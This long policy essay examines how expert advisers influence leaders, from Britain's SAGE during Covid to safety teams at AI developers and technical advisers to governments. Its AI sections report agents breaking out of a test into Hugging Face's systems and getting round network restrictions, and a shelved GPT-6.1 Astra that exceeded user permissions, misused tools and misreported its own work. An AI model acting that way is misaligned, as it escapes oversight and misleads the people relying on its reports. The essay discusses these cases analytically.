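SAGE then began to publish much more. In LSE's *Between science and policy* (2020), Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, called this visibility essential for checking the government's claim to be following the science. Vallance said in July that they had "definitely made a mistake" by not releasing minutes and papers quickly (Research Professional News, *Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty say advisory group should have published minutes*). He explained that SAGE's papers had historically come out only after an emergency. That custom is reasonable for a week-long flood but much less so for a pandemic.

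On 12 October the government released minutes from three weeks earlier, in which SAGE had listed a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown among the measures to consider introducing immediately. Ministers had chosen milder restrictions, and publication let the public see that they had gone against part of the advice. England entered a second lockdown on 5 November. It is hard to say how much SAGE's advice contributed, because infections and hospital admissions had also been rising for weeks.

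Stuart Wainwright, who ran the Government Office for Science during the pandemic, told the official Covid inquiry that publishing the advice led to more abuse of the scientists involved. openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told* reports that some needed counselling and security advice. So Vallance's original worry about security had some basis.

The argument that secrecy protects candour looks weaker. SAGE's minutes record a shared view and generally don't say who argued for what, so members could disagree in meetings without being named later. Secrecy also didn't guarantee independent thinking. In 2021 two Commons committees concluded that there had been some groupthink between scientists and government early in the pandemic, when SAGE was at its most private. There was too little publicity for Prat's model to predict this conformity, but scientists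 can also conform to impress each other or the ministers they advise.

Civil Service World's *Government 'not open enough' about science advice for Covid-19 measures, MPs say* reports that Clark's committee thought the early secrecy had hindered scrutiny and risked damaging public confidence. The Covid inquiry later recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly and applying the same transparency to other technical advice, according to East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The UK government responded that it had changed its guidance to let the devolved governments' chief scientific advisers observe SAGE from the start of an emergency.

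SAGE's later practice seems a sensible compromise for most public advice. The government can promptly publish the advice, the evidence and the members' names, but not who said what. It should also pay for the members' security. None of this helps an adviser who works alone, because publishing her name with the advice reveals her opinion.

### When the leader overrules or misrepresents the adviser

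A leader who overrules his hydrologist is doing his job, even if he is wrong. She has a stronger reason to go on record if he tells the public that she approved a plan she opposed. In either case she should usually speak to him first, because he may have misunderstood her or not know what his office has put out.

A written dissent is the mildest step. The hydrologist can write a page saying what she recommended, what the executive decided, what she expects to happen and what would show that she was wrong. She should give him a copy as well as filing one, or it will look like a trap. She gives up little by doing this and can go on working with him, but he can ignore it.

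In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned a vice-president in a memo that failing seals could cause a catastrophe. The following January, the company's managers overruled him and his colleagues the night before *Challenger* launched, and seven astronauts died. His memo later helped investigators establish what the company had known.

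Formal escalation means taking the question to somebody with the power to intervene. The most senior official in a British ministry can ask for a written direction if a minister wants to spend money in a way the official considers improper, unworkable or poor value. If the minister gives the direction, the official carries out the decision, but the direction shows that the minister was responsible, and the government normally publishes it. The hydrologist might go to the county auditor or to the state agency that inspects levees. Escalation suits cases where the executive may be breaking a rule or concealing a danger. It is a poor way to reopen an argument about whether $7 million would do more good in clinics, and he will probably trust her less afterwards.

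A public statement makes most sense when people are relying on something false. If the executive says that his hydrologist considers the levee safe and she doesn't, families may not move their children upstairs on a wet night. She should ask him to correct it, and how long she waits for the correction should depend on the forecast. If he refuses, she can check what the law and her contract allow, then say publicly what she advised without attacking the rest of his flood policy. Some employees of AI developers have faced similar choices about disclosing risks.

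An adviser who goes public can lose her appointment even if she hasn't misrepresented anyone. In October 2009 the British home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chairman of the government's drugs advisory council after Nutt publicly argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. Johnson said Nutt couldn't both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Nutt's supporters replied that he was describing the evidence, and several members of the council resigned.

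Resignation is justified when staying would mean carrying out or endorsing something the adviser believes is unlawful or dangerous. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned in March 2003 because she thought invading Iraq without a further United Nations resolution was illegal. The invasion went ahead. The government released her letter two years later but left out a passage, which journalists soon obtained.

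An adviser can resign only once, and her replacement may be easier to persuade. A threat to resign is also weaker if nobody knows she was advising. A leader who has appeared in public with his hydrologist to show that experts support him will have to explain why she left. If he has kept her out of sight, he may only need to advertise the job, so she should decide before resigning whether to make her reasons public.

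## Safety teams advising the leaders of AI developers

A safety team at an AI developer does much the same job as the county's hydrologist. Its researchers study what a new model might do wrong and recommend a safeguard, a delay or a limit, and then an executive decides. But the executive also has to consider a launch date and competitors, and may know far more about AI than a county executive knows about rivers.

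### Who decides and who advises

OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of the company's safety framework, the group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) mentions the same group and a board committee that oversees safety decisions. The post says the group "may" review these decisions, so the group might not see them all.

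Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its 2025 policy, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. If they chose to go ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint a majority of the directors. Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its February 2025 framework left approval of safeguards to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg leads.

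Sometimes a safety team can do more than advise. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking" evaluation that takes place before staff may use a model internally. It tests the model's alignment, meaning how well the model does what people intend. As long as leaders keep that rule, a failed test keeps staff from using the model internally unless somebody overrides it. Laws also make some promises harder to drop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act.

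*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings, including risk governance. But such a comparison can't show which advisers the chief executive listens to.

Reporting lines can also change faster than frameworks. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and one executive would take charge of both research and safety, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). That executive might get safety advice to the top faster, but would also answer for research progress. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team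 remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Neel Nanda's account from inside Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda runs a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, he said he used to assume that a company would already be doing anything that made it money and would block anything that didn't. He now considers that assumption "incredibly wrong".

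In his account, a company of more than about a thousand people has many decision-makers, each with their own advisers and something different to protect. If they disagree, the question goes up to someone senior enough to settle it. Hardly anyone has the job of looking across the whole company for things it has missed. Some safety measures that nobody opposes therefore won't happen, or will happen very late, unless the safety team does the work.

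An adviser in such a company has to find out which of several people will decide. Nanda thinks it helps to be known as a neutral technical adviser whom those people trust and call on. He wants his colleagues to say when a claimed danger is scaremongering, so that people listen to them when they say something is worrying. He attributes much of his manager Rohin Shah's influence to this approach.

Nanda lists four things that matter to the people who decide whether a safeguard goes into a product:

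- **Effectiveness:** Does it solve a problem they care about?
- **Side effects:** Does it make the model worse for ordinary users?
- **Running cost:** How much more does it cost to run the model?
- **Installation:** How much existing code has to change, and how many teams have to agree?

He says academic papers often neglect side effects. Suppose a monitor checks ten million requests a day for attempts at cybercrime, and 100 of them are real attempts. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly stops only one ordinary request in a thousand, it will still stop about 10,000 ordinary requests a day, or about 111 for every real attempt it catches.

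A safeguard can be hard to install even when running it takes almost no extra computation. Nanda imagines strengthening a model's internal representation of being ethical, which would add very little computation but require engineers to alter highly optimised code that many other teams use. Those teams would worry about their own products. A separate program that reads only the model's written output would meet less resistance.

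Leaders may accept safety measures with a high computing overhead after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A safety team would probably have found it much harder to get that overhead approved in June, before the breach.

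Nanda also advises researchers to write the code themselves, because a busy engineering team can more easily approve a finished change than build something on a colleague's word that it is a good idea. The hydrologist similarly drafted the council's resolution for her executive. Nanda also looks for techniques that product teams want for their own reasons, because it is easier to add a safety check to a system already in use. A company might monitor a model's written reasoning to stop it cheating on tasks, and later use the same system to look for deception.

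He would rather do this work before a crisis, because fixes rushed out to unblock a launch tend to be shallower. A safety framework helps by setting thresholds in advance, which he calls "managed crises". When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks, the company had already said it would have safeguards in place by a later threshold. This created interest in building them. Such a threshold works much like a policy window, except that the company chooses beforehand what will open it.

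Nanda talks a lot about trust and usefulness but says little about credit. He never suggests that managers approve his team's code because they can present it as their own, and he praises Shah by name. This is only weak evidence that credit doesn't matter, because the interviewer didn't ask about it and an employee is unlikely to say on a podcast that his superiors want credit. Approving a particular monitor also brings little credit, since few outsiders will ever know who approved it.

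### Beth Barnes's doubt

Beth Barnes founded METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. In the same interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours paraphrased a doubt she had expressed to him earlier that year. Many technical people join AI companies hoping to influence their biggest decisions, but this requires talking to everyone involved and building agreement among them. That is a specialised skill, and researchers may not be good at it because they spend most of their time on research.

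Nanda agreed that this was partly true. He thinks people can do much better if they join with a plan, though joining without one is probably better than nothing. He said most of the people who make DeepMind safer don't try to steer the organisation themselves. A few senior people do that, and the rest support them by showing that a technique works, making it cheaper or writing the code.

This answers Barnes's doubt fairly well for most researchers, because they don't need to be good at office politics if somebody they trust is. But the whole team then depends on a few people, and if those people leave or lose favour, the team may have no way to get good research to the developer's leaders.

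Barnes also thought that many researchers would have more freedom outside the companies. Nanda advises outsiders to convince a company's safety team first, because the team knows which tests the decision-makers trust and can work directly with the models. He recommends talking to the team's junior members, who have more time, and doing so throughout the research instead of only at the end.

### Responsible scaling policies

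Barnes's own organisation, METR (called ARC Evals until December 2023), shows that outsiders can influence AI developers. In 2023 its staff led the development of the responsible scaling policy. A developer with such a policy says in advance which dangerous capabilities would require which safeguards, and promises to stop if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals published an explanation of the general idea a week later.

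Anthropic's leaders could present the policy as their own, but the company's announcement thanked ARC Evals for originating the approach. Anthropic still got credit for going first, which doesn't fit the old advice that experts must stay out of sight.

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, and more companies did so afterward. Companies may have chosen different names partly to avoid adopting a rival's policy, but the frameworks also differed in content.

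In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy that dropped the pledge to pause. The company would no longer hold back alone unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new version relies more on published plans and risk reports.

That argument may be right, but it could have been raised just as easily in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company had written the promise, judged its own compliance, and could repeal it. METR could object publicly because its part in the idea was well known, but it had no vote.

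Later in 2026, OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic said its decision was unrelated to any security incident. It had already given up its promise to pause but still chose to delay, which suggests that the written pledge was a poor guide to what its leaders would do.

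### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, in October 2026. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan. OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The safety staff had found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also worse than its predecessor at reporting truthfully what it had and hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But it was less likely to give up on hard tasks, and a model that learns to get past obstacles may also ignore limits its user set on purpose. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company found these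 aims hard to balance.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the *Journal*, describing a trade-off involving safety and saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A safety expert was speaking by name about a decision that would disappoint customers, the day before the company's developer conference. Weaver's account of blame avoidance would predict something similar, though Jain may simply have been best able to explain the tests.

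Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that OpenAI should get "a fair bit of credit", but that a private company shouldn't be making such a decision.

The reports don't reveal whether Jain's team recommended shelving the model, who disagreed, or what Sam Altman, the chief executive, would have done without the team. He had reason to be careful anyway. Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had disclosed three days earlier that an agent in training had got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A few weeks after that, releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend if anything went wrong. But the leaders needed the safety staff's tests to know how the model behaved. The staff's information almost certainly mattered, even if the leaders would have reached the same conclusion without their advice.

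OpenAI said it would investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). If GPT-6.2 replaced the October release, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on the intended launch date in October.

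It is hard to tell how far OpenAI fixed the original problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's published safety report, which compares the new model and a companion called Sol with GPT-6 Astra, on sale since September. The new models did about as well on most alignment tests, but in one respect they were slightly less honest than what customers already had, because they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The report's comparison is not with the shelved GPT-6.1, so the new models may still be much better than the one OpenAI held back.

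The day after the release, OpenAI's post on managing risk cited the shelving as an example of how the company was pacing its work. By the start of December, according to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were also citing the training pause as a safety decision that had hurt them competitively. Both statements claim credit, and both may be true. They show that leaders could get some credit for caution afterwards, but they are weaker evidence that the leaders were cautious in order to get credit.

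### Differences from ministers and mayors

Safety researchers usually publish under their own names, and their reputations help them find other jobs, so a policy of keeping them anonymous would be unpopular and probably wouldn't work. Even when a recommendation is confidential, outsiders can often guess that the safety team wanted more testing. In Li's model, this tempts a leader to refuse the recommendation. Nanda's practice of saying when a danger is exaggerated should help, because outsiders will find it harder to guess the advice of a team that sometimes says a model is fine.

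Some of the executives are experts themselves. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, and Legg has worked on AI for decades. An executive like this may have good reasons to overrule a safety researcher, but admitting that she saw something he missed may also hurt his pride more than it would hurt a non-expert's.

An adviser can also be the source of an idea. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). By 1 December Altman and Brockman had proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. If Pachocki was advising them, the fact that he spoke first didn't deter them. But the three may have planned it together,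 and Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits, so their proposal was only an announcement.

Compared with the county executive's advisers, a safety team's biggest difficulty is that the public often can't see what harm a delay prevented. The executive had a reputational reason to follow private advice because a flood would eventually test the levee and voters would see the result. If a company withholds a model, the public never learns what the model would have done, and competitors can say that the company was simply slow.

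Releasing the model doesn't show whether the warning was right either. Suppose a safety team warns about ten models and correctly gives each a 10% chance of causing a serious incident. If the company releases them all and the risks are independent, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of them causes a serious incident, and the team would then look alarmist even though all its estimates were correct.

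A team can partly avoid this by predicting something that will be visible sooner. For example, it could predict that the model will exceed its instructions in at least 5% of a new set of tests, and let somebody else run the tests. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been easier to stop than a model whose danger was more speculative, because its failures had already happened in testing and a customer could understand them.

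### Reputation without substance

Safety work can also improve leaders' reputations while changing very little. A company might employ respected researchers and publish a framework, use both to win over regulators and recruits, and still release whatever it likes. Boswell would call this a legitimizing use of expertise. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, says he thinks many of the companies' views on safety are genuine, but points out that they also have commercial worries, including cheaper rival models that anyone can download and run.

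Defenders of safety work inside these companies can reply that some of it is expensive, and that 20% more computing is a lot to pay for appearances. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that after the Hugging Face attack the company stopped some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of OpenAI's tests the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with an earlier model to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also published less flattering results, including that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, which a company interested only in its image might have left out.

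This is a good reply, but many of the figures come from the companies. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base its proposed limits partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that outsiders can't verify the values it has published. Embedded outside evaluators would help check such figures.

A leader's motives can affect how long a safeguard lasts. A monitor catches the same attacks whether the executive approved it out of conviction or for a magazine profile. But a leader who wants only the reputation has no reason to keep funding it once people lose interest, like the county executive who might cut the levee's maintenance. So the safety team should check whether the monitor is still running six months later and whether anybody reads its alerts.

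Staff can also hold leaders to their public claims. An executive who has said publicly that he won't release models below a certain standard will find it awkward to override the team that applies it. This pressure has limits, as Anthropic showed when it abandoned its pledge despite some criticism.

Safety work inside AI companies is most likely to be genuine when it has stopped or changed something the leaders wanted. By that standard, OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence than any safety framework, though it was one decision and the next release came within two months.

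### Quiet advice and public positions

The main argument for advising quietly is that executives are more likely to consult people who don't embarrass them. A researcher who criticises the company on a podcast may make them more suspicious of the whole safety team. She can still be blunt internally, for example in a memo to colleagues, who can check her claims against confidential results.

But the public may take the researchers' silence as reassurance. If the people closest to the models talk only about promising techniques, a legislator could reasonably conclude that they have things under control. Some of those researchers may privately think the whole industry should stop. Critics argue that those who keep quiet about this are helping to mislead people, and that if a few respected employees spoke up, it would be easier for others, including their bosses, to do the same.

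In July 2026 staff published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman also called for a slower pace. The leaders used language very close to the staff's, and OpenAI's November post also included the word "pacing". The leaders had other reasons to change their position, since the Hugging Face attack also happened in July and more incidents came to light afterwards, so the letter may have influenced only their wording. At the least, the staff's speaking first didn't stop the leaders from taking the same position.

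Taking public positions can hurt safety advisers, although the clearest recent dispute was about something less public. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

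The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They said Korbak had believed he was following company policy when he talked to outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. They added that executives and board members had supported Balesni's efforts to keep advanced models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang said OpenAI had told her she was fired for accessing an executive's inbox. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

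Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI says it found more than the letter describes but won't give details. Even if OpenAI's reasons were good, the dismissals may discourage other staff. The researchers were doing much of what Nanda recommends, building trust with outside safety groups and winning support from senior people. If their former colleagues no longer know which conversations are allowed, they will probably have fewer of them. Legal protection for staff who report risks doesn't help much with these ordinary conversations.

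David Robinson left OpenAI after the dismissals. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* calls him the company's head of safety, though his job seems to have been narrower. He explained his departure in *The Atlantic*, criticising OpenAI's culture and its approach to building AI. He argued that developers need new science to ensure that far more capable models will act safely. He could say this more freely after leaving, but he could no longer raise it in OpenAI's meetings.

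Quiet advice seems the better choice for most technical safeguards, because the executive and the researcher usually both want them to work and few outsiders could judge the details. Quiet advice is a poor way to decide whether a company should build a more dangerous model at all. The leaders have a large financial interest in building it, and the people who would bear the risk have no part in the conversation. Staff who believe the company should not build the model have good reason to say so publicly, preferably together and without revealing confidential details.

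Many employees seem to want something in between. Exame reported that in November people at both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control, and that the public might never get some of them. Talking to reporters anonymously is less risky than signing a letter, but readers then have a harder time judging how much the speaker knows, and the executives may spend the next week looking for the source instead of discussing the models.

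## Technical experts advising governments on AI

When ChatGPT made AI a political issue at the end of 2022, few governments employed anyone who could test such a system, so they borrowed experts from companies, universities and charities. Britain and California gave their experts public titles. In Washington, the public did not know what some influential advisers had written or who paid them.

### Britain's summit and its AI institute

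In March 2023 the British government published a relaxed policy paper on AI that described the danger to human survival only as "high impact, low probability". By November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and turned a new taskforce into a permanent institute for testing AI models.

Two technology investors did much of the work in between. Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people found start-ups, and chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds research. According to TIME, he helped design the taskforce that spring, modelling it on Britain's vaccine taskforce. Ian Hogarth had invested in several AI companies, including Anthropic, and in April he warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI". He became the taskforce's chair in June, according to Civil Service World's *Government AI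 taskforce to become an institute*, and the government promised the taskforce £100 million. Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023) reported that in August the government chose Clifford and a former senior diplomat, Jonathan Black, to prepare the summit.

Sunak announced the summit's results himself in his closing speech on 2 November. He said that every country there had signed the first international statement on the risks of AI (UK government, 2023). Some people had opposed inviting China and others had said it would never agree, and he told the audience that "both were wrong". The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute the same day, with Hogarth as chair.

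The press mostly treated the summit as Sunak's. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the bletchley ai summit actually achieve?*, called it his "brainchild" and an attempt to secure a political legacy. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the prime minister's "jamboree" had moved the world forward on AI safety.

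Clifford helped Sunak get credit for the reasoning behind the summit. On 8 November, when MPs questioned him for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Clifford called it the prime minister's "observation in the summer". By his account, Sunak had observed that AI models already surprised their developers, who would soon release others that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Nobody could predict what these would be able to do. Clifford had been investing in new technology for twelve years and could surely have worked this out himself.

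Clifford was more direct about what the summit had achieved. Twenty-eight countries had signed the declaration and agreed to produce a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nine developers had agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Clifford explained that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, largely by itself, when it had no serious competitor. It would face much more pressure to release its next model quickly, and no company knew enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. He admitted that in the summer his team would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

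The testing agreement was voluntary, but the institute has lasted. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. As of 2026, AISI says it tests leading models before release, informs British and allied policymakers about new capabilities and risks, and carries out and funds research, including more than £15 million in grants. Its director, Henry de Zoete, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser.

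Clifford and Hogarth clearly affected the institute's design, but Sunak might have taken an interest in AI without them. Researchers had been lobbying ministers about AI's risks for years, and one said he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. ChatGPT and a series of public warnings had opened what Kingdon would call a policy window. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* points out that concrete announcements were not guaranteed before the summit, so the preparation probably mattered more than the original idea.

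Because Clifford's role was public, MPs and reporters could ask about his interests. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, pointed out that two co-founders of DeepMind had invested in Entrepreneur First, though this doesn't show that he gave biased advice. His prominence under Sunak didn't end his influence, since he went on to lead work on the next government's plan for AI and economic growth. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that Sunak, who became an adviser himself, sought official advice in 2025 on taking a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic.

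### RAND, the congressional fellows and Biden's order

In October 2023 the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was placing people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen of them. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such fellows while they work for the government.

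Three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require developers of advanced AI to have a licence.

Open Philanthropy had long worried that AI might threaten human survival. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, and the foundation had given OpenAI $30 million. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on laws that might benefit their backers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would neglect the harms AI was already causing and would not know who had influenced it.

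Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no particular policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk, and didn't direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied that anyone was motivated by money. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than small rivals, though critics thought only large companies could afford a licence. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said that the senator "is the decider of the policy" and that senior aides supervised his fellow.

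The word "hidden" is only partly fair, because Horizon listed fellows and their previous jobs on its website, which Politico used. But a voter reading a senator's bill had no reason to look there, and Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The denial of screening is also somewhat inconsistent with a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said candidates didn't need any particular worldview.

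In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research institute RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to people in another donor's network and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the document wasn't final, which is a good reason to withhold a draft but a weaker reason to withhold its author's name. In September Alstott testified publicly to a Senate panel about the dangers of AI, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from him and others had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". Congress didn't pass a licensing law.

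President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. The text in the Federal Register (2023) directs agencies to consider views from industry, universities and civil society, but like most such orders, it doesn't name the outsiders who helped draft it.

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. The Republican senator Ted Cruz summarised the report in a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to his summary, RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. An AI researcher complained to Politico that RAND had supplied the first recommendations instead of helping the administration with its own priorities, and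 called this an "influence operation". Liberty Nation, an opinion site, repeated the phrase.

RAND described its part more modestly, saying it made initial recommendations for some provisions. It told Fox News, in *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* (2025), that its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in the order and that its researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. Both accounts could be true, because a White House official can ask for a draft and then use most of it.

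Cruz also noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress that September. This is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks, because if RAND was already helping the White House by then, its official would naturally recommend the same things in public, and some of the ideas may have started in the White House.

Experts on loan from other institutions could also hold visible posts. Ben Buchanan worked on AI policy in Biden's White House while on leave from Georgetown University, where his research centre got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites records showing that Georgetown kept paying him and that the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only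 to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It had lasted less than fifteen months. The AI safety institute that the Biden administration set up inside a federal standards agency survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, according to Fortune (2026).

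### California's expert report and SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced his AI advisers before they had written anything. On 29 September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The same day, he said that leading academics would help the state work out better rules. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, a former judge who runs the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. It published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments, and issued the final version in June.

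The report recommended that developers report serious incidents and disclose more about how they manage risks, that outsiders check their claims, and that staff who report dangers have legal protection. It took no position on any particular bill.

Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and in July he added disclosure rules that drew on the report. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

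The law also protects some staff who report risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that it has broken the law, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

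This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or handle such risks. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The law also does not list outside evaluators among those to whom employees can make protected disclosures, so it might not have helped a researcher whose employer objected to such a conversation.

Newsom presented SB 53 as the first law of its kind in the country and the result of the report he had requested. His announcement quoted both Wiener and the group's three leaders, so the experts and the governor could all claim credit. The report also helped Newsom explain why he was signing an AI safety bill from Wiener after vetoing the senator's previous one. Boswell would call this substantiating use, although it doesn't mean Newsom ignored what the experts wrote.

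Wiener's bill included whistleblower protections before the draft report came out, so the report can't have been their source, though it may have helped keep them in the bill. The experts had more influence on the disclosure rules, which came after the draft, but SB 1047 had contained something similar.

Two expensive ideas did less well. One version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed this before the final vote. The law also planned a public computing cluster but left its funding to a later budget. State AI laws also came under federal threat in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states over them and threatened to withhold federal broadband money, according to a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats.

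### Outside audits and the White House Accord

Researchers had been proposing outside audits for years before California considered them. In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of colleagues recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and pay for them. They reasoned that outsiders have little reason to trust a company's claims about its own safety if nobody else can check them. Developers later began letting outside groups such as METR test some models, but on terms the developers set.

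State laws have so far added more disclosure than auditing. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 without the proposed audit requirement. New York finalized its RAISE Act in 2026. From January 2027, the act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

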